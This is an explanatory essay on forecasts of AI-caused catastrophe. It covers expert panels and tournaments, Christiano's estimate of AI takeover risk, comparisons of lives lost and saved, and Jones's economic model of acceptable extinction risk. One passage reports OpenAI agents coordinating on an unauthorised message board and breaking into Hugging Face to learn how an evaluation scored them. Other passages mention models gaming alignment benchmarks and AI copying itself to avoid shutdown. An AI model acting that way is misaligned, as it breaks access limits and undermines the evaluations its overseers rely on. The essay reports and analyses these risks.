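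The exact wording of a forecasting question also determines which events count. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

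When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, it reported members' predictions of how others would judge the pace of AI progress as if they were the probability of each pace. It revised the report after readers pointed out the error.

Reporting only the median, the forecast with half the answers above it and half below, can also hide disagreement. Suppose five experts give 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 17%, so an expected-value calculation based on the median would not reflect how worried two of the five are. Real panels are similarly divided. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between LEAP's experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

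The organisers also collect written reasons, which can show whether two people who chose the same number meant the same thing. Two experts who would want different precautions might both give 5%, one because takeover by machines seems possible but unlikely, and the other because he or she is confident that AI will cause terrible disasters and doubts only that they would kill 800 million people.

### Why nobody has a track record

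Weather forecasters can check their 10% forecasts because they make thousands of them and can see whether it rains about a tenth of the time. Forecasts of an AI-caused global catastrophe cannot be checked this way, because none has ever happened and forecasters cannot wait for several to occur. Even a long safe period would provide little evidence about which estimate was better. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of catastrophe this century, another gives 10%, and the century passes safely. The first person gave this outcome a 99% probability and the second gave it 90%, so the result favours the first estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

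Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the same problem as slow feedback and a lack of good proxies, meaning earlier outcomes that would help forecasters judge the long-run danger. Tests of AI systems do not yet provide such proxies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

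The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament also made it possible to check participants' accuracy on short-run questions, which is one possible proxy for the accuracy of their long-run forecasts.

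The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the tournament's forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

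The experts' more accurate short-run forecasts on some subjects give little reason to trust them more on catastrophe. Superforecasters did better on other subjects, and the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical. More importantly, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their concern about the long run were all close to zero.

The results do support using a median, which was considerably more accurate than the typical individual. They also favour simple methods, since neither individual forecasters nor group medians beat a rule that extended the current trend. This is a reason to take the $87 billion projection for cybercrime seriously. Extending the trend doesn't help with forecasting extinction, because the trend is zero until the event happens.

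### Months of argument, little agreement

The tournament's organisers also hoped that participants would persuade each other, and rewarded them for sharing their best arguments during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The two sides differed most over long-run threats from AI.

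The Forecasting Research Institute then held a smaller, more intensive debate over eight weeks in April and May 2023, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters, and the 11 concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields. Many of the concerned participants came through staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, or through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

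Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which billions of people lived under machine control would not count. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left the concerned group's estimate more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the project's arguments.

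Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

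The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. If the yearly risk behind the sceptics' 30% were constant, the chance of such an outcome before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their estimate of existential catastrophe by then. Some of the difference arises because the thousand-year question also counted milder outcomes, and some because the sceptics believed AI would take centuries to become dominant. Many sceptics found even their own low estimates worrying.

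These views came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting the future. The distrust is reasonable, because five steps that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all holding. But the same arithmetic can support the concerned group, which argued that avoiding extinction also requires many things to go right. The two groups would need to agree on which outcome would happen by default before the calculation could settle their disagreement.

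The organisers looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer to a question like that would close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. Sceptics would respond most to lethal technologies and to demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, and the concerned group to progress in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The near-term economic effects of AI were not important to either group's view of the danger, so faster growth or a disappointing productivity figure would do little to settle the argument.

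### What recent AI systems have done

Some of the evidence sceptics asked for has begun to appear. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 after coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an evaluation was scoring them, so the break-in is stronger evidence that AI agents will work together to get around restrictions than that they seek lasting power.

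Anthropic has argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

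Safety that depends on the models' limited ability is unlikely to last if they keep improving. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

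### Even odds within three years

In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a far higher estimate than the panel's. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training AI from human feedback, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the lecture, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people would be powerless to stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible.

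In an interview a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

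LEAP's median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even under rapid progress. The other forecast, a 50% chance of AI takeover, is for a different event, since people might survive a takeover, although Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many would die. Even if only one takeover in five killed more than a tenth of humanity, that forecast would imply a 10% chance of a global catastrophe, ten times the panel's figure and over a slightly shorter period.

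The panel answered before the Hugging Face break-in and the months that Christiano found most alarming. News of faster progress alone should not change its 1% forecast much, because the forecast already assumes AI that rivals the best humans by 2030. Evidence that such systems escape control could change it more.

The main disagreement is probably about whether people would react in time. Christiano expects that if AI rapidly improves itself, developers will eventually lose control of it. He also thinks slowing down would be very risky for them, because their security is weak and someone could steal the models or the methods while they waited. Some of the panellists instead expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before the worst could happen. Their view is more plausible if the first serious failures are visible and limited, and if months or years pass before the next ones.

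Christiano has studied the problem for longer than most of the panel, but people who believe AI is dangerous are also more likely to make a career of studying it. His forecast allows a modest test soon. If companies develop AI as fast as they can and there has been no takeover by November 2029, that outcome will favour a 1% forecast over a 50% forecast by about two to one.

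## Benefit and risk forecasts side by side

Researchers can compare AI's benefits with its dangers by asking people for one overall verdict, or by converting separate forecasts of good and bad outcomes into a common unit, such as lives. Verdicts are easy to collect but show little about how people weigh a small chance of disaster. Using a common unit makes the weighing explicit, but the result then depends on assumptions the forecasters didn't make.

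### Asking for one verdict

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist one day and divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

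About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Nearly two-thirds of all the researchers gave some probability to both extremes.

Someone who thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one may still consider AI a bad bet. A person who gives extinction a 5% chance and a good outcome the other 95% should favor going ahead only if they consider extinction less than 19 times as bad as the good outcome is good. Many people would consider it far worse. The 68% figure doesn't reflect this because it counts only which outcome each person considers more likely.

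The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster than the current rate, 35% chose slower, and 27% chose the current rate. Only 15% of the people invited took part, and AI has progressed rapidly in the three years since, so these answers are now mainly of historical interest.

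The LEAP panel gave newer answers in April and May 2026. One question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI will be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Experts who had answered the question nine months earlier raised their average rating from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

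The scale measures only the size of the effect. An AI that cured most diseases could reach the same level as one that killed most people, so the higher scores don't indicate growing optimism.

In the same wave, the Institute asked whether AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be good or bad. Among experts, 57.5% expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. But 68.4% of experts also thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, so at least a quarter of experts must have expected both that harm and a positive impact overall. The question covers only the years to 2046, while the panel's median expert, assuming rapid AI progress, put half of this century's risk of an AI catastrophe after 2050.

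Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years. A third of the public expected equal amounts of good and harm. The two groups disagreed more about benefits than about dangers. AI was expected to help medical care by 84% of experts and 44% of the public, while 20% of experts and 35% of the public thought major harm to humans was likely.

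The two surveys disagree much more about the public than about the experts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, LEAP's public group consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research, which may be one reason for the disagreement. The Institute reweights their answers to match the US population, but weighting by characteristics such as age would not correct for an unusual interest in forecasting.

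Pew's result looks closer to ordinary opinion. In a 2026 Pew survey, 16% of American adults expected AI's effect on society to be positive and 40% expected a negative effect, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American polls based on random samples and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. The size of the gap depended heavily on the wording. When Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited, 52% said more concerned, 9% said more excited, and 37% chose a middle answer. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. In a later Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

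### Deaths caused and deaths avoided

The LEAP panel's separate forecasts of AI-caused catastrophe and of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria allow a more explicit comparison, with lives as the common unit. The calculation needs four assumptions:

1. The world has 8 billion people throughout, and a catastrophe kills a tenth of them, or 800 million. This is the smallest toll that the panel's definition allows.

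2. A catastrophe happens at most once, and is equally deadly under slow and rapid progress.

3. The difference in disease deaths between the scenarios grows steadily from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million a year in 2050, then stays at that level until 2100.

4. The difference between the median forecasts is the effect of faster progress.

Moving from slow to rapid AI progress raises the probability of catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%, which adds 0.04 × 800 million = 32 million expected deaths. Over the same period, the faster progress prevents ½ × 20 × 1.15 million = 11.5 million deaths from disease.

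By 2100, the probability rises from 2% to 10%, which adds 0.08 × 800 million = 64 million expected deaths. Disease deaths avoided rise to 11.5 million + 50 × 1.15 million = 69 million. Rapid progress therefore causes almost three times as many expected deaths as it prevents by 2050, but by 2100 it prevents slightly more than it causes.

The near tie in 2100 disappears if the catastrophe is any worse than the minimum.

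| Share of humanity killed | Extra expected deaths by 2050 | Extra expected deaths by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 million | 64 million |
| 30% | 96 million | 192 million |
| Everyone | 320 million | 640 million |
| Disease deaths avoided, for comparison | 11.5 million | 69 million |

The 2100 totals break even if the average catastrophe kills about 11% of humanity. A realistic average is probably much higher. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median forecasts were 6% for extinction and 20% for any global catastrophe, which suggests that about three in ten catastrophes would kill everyone. If the other seven each killed a tenth of humanity, the average toll would be about 3 billion, and the extra expected deaths by 2100 would be about 237 million.

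The third assumption favors rapid progress, because disease deaths would presumably keep falling after 2050 in the slow scenario too, leaving fewer for faster AI to prevent. If the difference in deaths between the scenarios shrank steadily to zero by 2100, faster AI would prevent about 40 million deaths instead of 69 million. But these three diseases are a small part of what better medicine could treat, and the calculation leaves out cancer, heart disease and dementia.

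Counting deaths also leaves out the benefit of longer lives, since everyone dies eventually. Years of life are a better unit. If each victim of a catastrophe loses 40 years on average, the 64 million expected deaths amount to about 2.6 billion lost years of life, or about four months for each of the 8 billion people alive. If rapid progress lengthened their lives by more than that on average, that gain alone would outweigh the added risk of the mildest catastrophe. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the average gain would have to be a little over three years to offset the added risk.

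The panel's ten-year difference in US life expectancy for 2100 is well above both thresholds. But most people alive today will have died by then, and the forecast covers only one rich country. An average gain of four months for people now alive looks easy to reach if rapid progress has anything like the effect the panel expects. A gain of three years is possible but much less certain, because it would require large improvements within a few decades, in poor countries as well as rich ones.

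### From forecasts to effects

Even a clear result from this calculation would not show whether governments should speed AI up or slow it down. The fourth assumption is that the difference between two conditional forecasts is the effect of faster progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk.

The risk under slow progress depends on why progress is slow. An expert may assume that current methods stop working, so nobody can build a dangerous system. If a government instead slowed AI by law, the methods would still work and someone might use them in secret or abroad, so the risk could be well above 2%. Another expert might assume that a war had cut off the supply of chips, which would make slow progress look more dangerous than it would be in peacetime.

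The scenarios also describe AI only as of 2030, so powerful AI could still arrive later in the slow scenario. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2050 as the expected date if it happens. Unless the experts think slow progress is very unlikely, they must expect such AI later in the century in many slow-progress futures. The drop from 10% to 2% may therefore reflect a belief that powerful AI is safer if it arrives later, more than a belief that the danger depends on whether it arrives at all.

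Another problem is that these forecasts are medians, while expected deaths depend on mean probabilities. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. When they asked directly about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. If LEAP's means were 1.8 times its medians, the smaller of these two ratios, the extra expected deaths by 2100 would rise from 64 million to 115 million. The estimated benefit could not rise as much, because in 2050 faster AI could save at most the 1.65 million people expected to die of the three diseases under slow progress.

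The calculation also leaves out later generations. On an impersonal view, the table's third row would need a far larger number.

### Early harms and late cures

Under the assumptions above, the panel's forecasts imply that 83% of the disease deaths avoided by 2100 would fall after 2050, but half of the added catastrophe risk would fall before then. Measured in lives, this suggests nearly the opposite of the usual claim that AI's benefits come first and its dangers later.

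Rapid progress raises the median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from 0.08% to 1%. Even at the minimum death toll, that increase amounts to about 7.4 million expected deaths. The disease deaths avoided would not reach that total until 2046. Expected deaths from catastrophe also keep growing, and if the risk after 2050 is spread evenly over time, the disease deaths avoided would not catch up until about 2090.

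Smaller AI disasters should also come before most of the cures, since the median expert gave a 50% chance that the first major AI disaster, if one happens, will happen by 2035.

The benefits appear late partly because of the questions asked. The Forecasting Research Institute reported forecasts of disease deaths for 2050 and life expectancy for 2100, and the calculation assumes that benefits grow steadily from 2030. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases by 2036, would place much more of the benefit before 2050. The early harms are also uncertain because they depend on very small probabilities that nobody can check.

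The usual order does hold for money. The median expert expected Americans to report $31 billion in losses from online crime in 2026 if AI progress is rapid and $25 billion if it is slow. For 2028, the figures were $50 billion and $35 billion. About half of American adults (roughly 130 million people) have used a chatbot. At the panel's average value of $450 a month, chatbots would be worth about $700 billion a year to them. That estimate is surely too high, because many of these people rarely use chatbots. But even a tenth of it would be more than twice the total loss forecast for 2026, most of which would happen without AI.

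AI's present benefits are mostly convenience and saved time, while the largest health gains the panel forecasts are decades away. People who call AI good in the short run are therefore right about everyday services, but their claim is much weaker if "good" means saving lives.

### How likely is rapid progress?

All these totals compare a world of rapid progress with a world of slow progress, without accounting for how likely either is. A low probability of rapid progress reduces its expected harms and benefits by the same proportion, so it does not change which is larger. The probability does affect which precautions are worthwhile, because a safety measure that costs the same in every scenario is better value if rapid progress has a 50% chance than if it has a 5% chance.

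In the first LEAP survey, in the summer of 2025, the Institute asked experts to forecast what percentage of the panel's members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Its launch report presented the average answers as the average expert's probabilities, 23% for rapid progress by 2030 and 28% for slow progress. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* compared the difference to that between a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote and a 55% chance of victory.

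The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far an expert's own probability can be from their forecast of the panel's answers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it does not. The expected share of the panel is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This is the best answer under squared error, which the Institute uses to score forecasts. Under absolute error, an expert with the same beliefs would do best to answer 20%, the share in the more likely case.

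Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and the full question, including the scenario descriptions, ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. Some answers are therefore probably real probabilities and others predicted shares, and nobody can now tell which are which.

The Institute corrected its report, but Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended the method. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas the Institute can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts of them. He added that the report's main findings had other support. titotal accepted that scoring is useful but argued that the Institute should also have asked for each person's own probability of each scenario, since someone who expects rapid progress and someone who expects the panel to vote at random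 could give the same answer.

The three choices also included no option for experts who expected less progress than the slow scenario, in which robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. The predicted vote for "slow" may therefore include people who thought even that scenario too optimistic.

Karger and colleagues' survey on the economy asked directly how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were. The average economist gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%, leaving 38.6% for slow progress. The combined figure does not separate rapid progress from moderate progress.

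The 2026 forecasts for artificial general intelligence provide a rough check. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would recognise it before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039, which together imply about a 20% chance by 2039. To qualify, AI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The rapid scenario is less strict about office work, but it also requires capable robots and has to arrive nine years earlier. If the experts were consistent, they probably gave the full scenario well below a 20% chance by 2030.

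The reporting error matters less for the overall risk of catastrophe than the missing forecast for moderate progress. If the original shares were probabilities, moderate progress would have a 49% chance. The risk of catastrophe by 2100 under moderate progress presumably lies between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress, so the overall risk would be between 3.8% and 7.8%. If the probabilities were instead 10% for rapid progress, 50% for moderate and 40% for slow, the range would be 2.8% to 6.8%. Correcting the error would therefore lower the estimate by about one percentage point, while the unknown risk under moderate progress leaves a range of about four points.

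The 2025 answers may also be out of date. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Software tasks are only one part of the rapid scenario, but a panel that expected eight months of progress and saw most of it within weeks should probably raise its probability of rapid progress. In the calculation above, every ten percentage points of probability moved from slow to rapid progress add 6.4 million expected catastrophe deaths by 2100 at the minimum toll and avoid 6.9 million deaths from disease.

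## How much risk growth and longer lives could justify

Counting deaths and years of life leaves out the higher incomes that many people expect from AI. Including them requires an exchange rate between money and lives, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones built into a model of whether to use advanced AI at all. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), found that the highest acceptable risk of human extinction could be anywhere from about 2% to 95%. The figure depends mainly on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer and on whether AI also lengthens lives.

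### What a year of life is worth

US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that people would pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. A 40-year-old may have 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. Jones put average American consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. An average person would therefore give up about 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing a year of life.

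### When to switch AI off

Jones imagined a social planner, a single decision-maker who wants to maximize total welfare. The planner can run an advanced AI for T years, which raises consumption at a rate of g per year and adds extinction risk at a hazard rate of d per year. For simplicity, Jones assumed that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors then consume the same amount forever. The chance of survival is e^(−dT), and survivors consume c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is initial consumption.

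Let u(c) be the welfare that a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero. The planner chooses T to make e^(−dT) × u(c) as large as possible. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply this total without changing the best T. At the best T, the derivative is zero, so:

d × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / d

Here u′(c) is the extra welfare per unit of extra consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the welfare of a year of life into money, and dividing the result by c converts it into years of consumption. The planner should therefore stop when a year of life is worth g/d years of consumption.

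Suppose g is 10% and d is 1%. At the start, another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, while the added risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so the planner switches AI on. As people get richer, they value a year of life more. Once they value it at ten years of consumption, which is g/d, the loss from the added risk equals the gain. If d is 2%, the added risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the beginning, so the planner never switches AI on.

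How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, welfare is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c). It reaches ten when ln(c) is 4, at about 55 times today's consumption. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

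At a coefficient of 2, welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to its starting level. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner runs AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk of extinction. At a coefficient of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%.

### Why even infinite wealth may justify little risk

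The results differ so much because welfare has a ceiling whenever the coefficient is above 1. On Jones's scale, a year of present American life is worth 6, and at a coefficient of 2 the ceiling is 7. Doubling consumption raises welfare to 6.5, and doubling it again raises it only to 6.75. Even infinite wealth would make life just one-sixth better, which cannot justify a large risk of losing the 6 people already have. Logarithmic welfare has no ceiling, so enough growth can justify almost any risk. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) says that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more years to enjoy what they have.

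However, the ceiling may not be fixed. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, Houlden reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with unlimited wealth today can live better than someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because they can buy medicines, foods and devices that didn't exist then. If AI invents equally important things, it would raise the ceiling, and larger risks might be worth taking. The objection is serious because new inventions are much of what people hope to get from AI.

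How long people would want AI to run also depends on their income. At a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would want AI to run for more than 11 years instead of 4.5. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that poorer countries may accept more risk for this reason, and that AI entrepreneurs may also be more willing to gamble than the average person. But people cannot each choose their own level of extinction risk, because whoever runs the AI chooses for everyone.

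### How fragile the stopping rule is

Jones calls the hazard rates of 1% and 2% "completely made up". With logarithmic welfare, the best choice is to run AI for 40 years if the rate is 1% and not at all if it is 2%. If a planner thinks the two rates are equally likely and learns nothing more before deciding, the best choice is to run AI for about seven and a half years, at a total risk of about 11%. Wrongly running AI for 40 years is worse than wrongly not running it, because it lowers expected welfare by about 25% if the hazard is 2% but raises it by about 12% if the hazard is 1%.

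The value of a year of life is nearly as important. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used a newer consumption figure of $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption instead of six. A planner with logarithmic welfare and a 2% hazard would then run AI for about five years instead of leaving it off. Most economists would consider this change minor, but it reverses one of the main results.

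### A one-time gamble, with and without longer lives

In Jones's richer model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adopting it brings a single, immediate risk of extinction instead of a yearly hazard rate. The model gives the highest risk at which the planner would still adopt AI.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve mortality, which doubles life expectancy to 200.

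| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the row for a coefficient of 2, the planner discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and by another 1% for mortality. An endless future at the ceiling of 7 is worth 7 / 0.02 = 350. People start one unit below the ceiling and approach it as they get richer. This shortfall reduces that value by 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI, and by 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with it. The future is therefore worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption removes the shortfall but raises the cutoff only to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

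If AI halves mortality, the total discount falls to 1.5% a year. The future with AI is then worth 7 / 0.015 − 1 / 0.115, or about 458, and the cutoff rises to 29%.

Jones explains this jump by saying that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as existential risk. Extra income loses its value as people approach the ceiling, but an extra year of life is worth as much as a year that extinction would take away. Halving mortality gives the planner a third more discounted years of life, and a 25% risk of extinction would cancel that gain. Longer lives alone justify a 25% risk at any coefficient, and extra income adds only a few percentage points at coefficients of 2 and 3.

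The growth-only cutoff of 4.9% is almost the same as AI researchers' median estimate in 2023 of a 5% risk of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their mean estimate was 16.2%. A planner with a coefficient of 2 who expected only faster growth would be close to indifferent about accepting a 5% risk and would refuse a 16.2% risk. If the planner also expected AI to halve mortality, both risks would be acceptable, so in this model the medical forecast matters more than the difference between the median and the mean.

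Halving mortality would be a far larger gain than forecasters expect. Experts on the LEAP panel gave median forecasts, under rapid AI progress, of 5% growth in 2050 and a US life expectancy of 95 years instead of 85 in 2100. If AI raised growth to 5% and lengthened lives in that proportion from the start, the cutoff at a coefficient of 2 would be about 8%. If the longer lives came only after 75 years, the cutoff would be about 4%.

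A similar model produced far lower cutoffs. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) considered an AI takeover that either kills everyone immediately or raises growth to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts a risk of up to 45% if welfare is logarithmic, but only 0.28% at a coefficient of 1.5 and about 0.001% at a coefficient of 2.

The main reason is that their figures imply a very high value of life. At a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $17 million at Jones's consumption level. People pay far less than that for safety. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption and everything else stayed the same, the 0.28% cutoff would be about 16%. Their finding that almost no risk is acceptable therefore depends on more than ordinary risk aversion.

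### Giving the future more weight

In Jones's model, caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk only if AI leaves mortality unchanged. When Jones lowered the discount rate, which can be negative because it is net of births, from 1% to −0.45%, the cutoff for infinite consumption at a coefficient of 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the total discount, including mortality, approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because the planner would be risking an endless future for a limited gain.

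If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from about 30% to 91%. The total discount is then 0.05% a year with AI and 0.55% without it, so the future with AI contains 11 times as many discounted years of life. A planner who adds up those years would accept up to a 10-in-11 chance of extinction, or 91%, to get that future.

This result depends heavily on Jones's assumption that mortality would stay at 1% forever without AI. If ordinary medicine would also halve mortality, but 50 years later than AI would, the cutoff falls from 91% to about 22%. Even the 22% mostly reflects a larger population, because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, and 50 extra years of low mortality leave about 28% more people alive in every later year. For those who give great weight to the future, the cutoff therefore depends heavily on whether AI would change medicine permanently or only bring its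 advances forward.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much a larger population is worth. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) calculated risk cutoffs for an AI that doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The cutoff was 52% if every additional person counted fully, 36% if welfare rose with the logarithm of population, and 8% if the value of each additional person fell even faster. Jones's original model gave about 30%.

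### Extinction and separate deaths

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because both give each individual a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people instinctively reject this equivalence, and that a model reflecting their view could have lower cutoffs.

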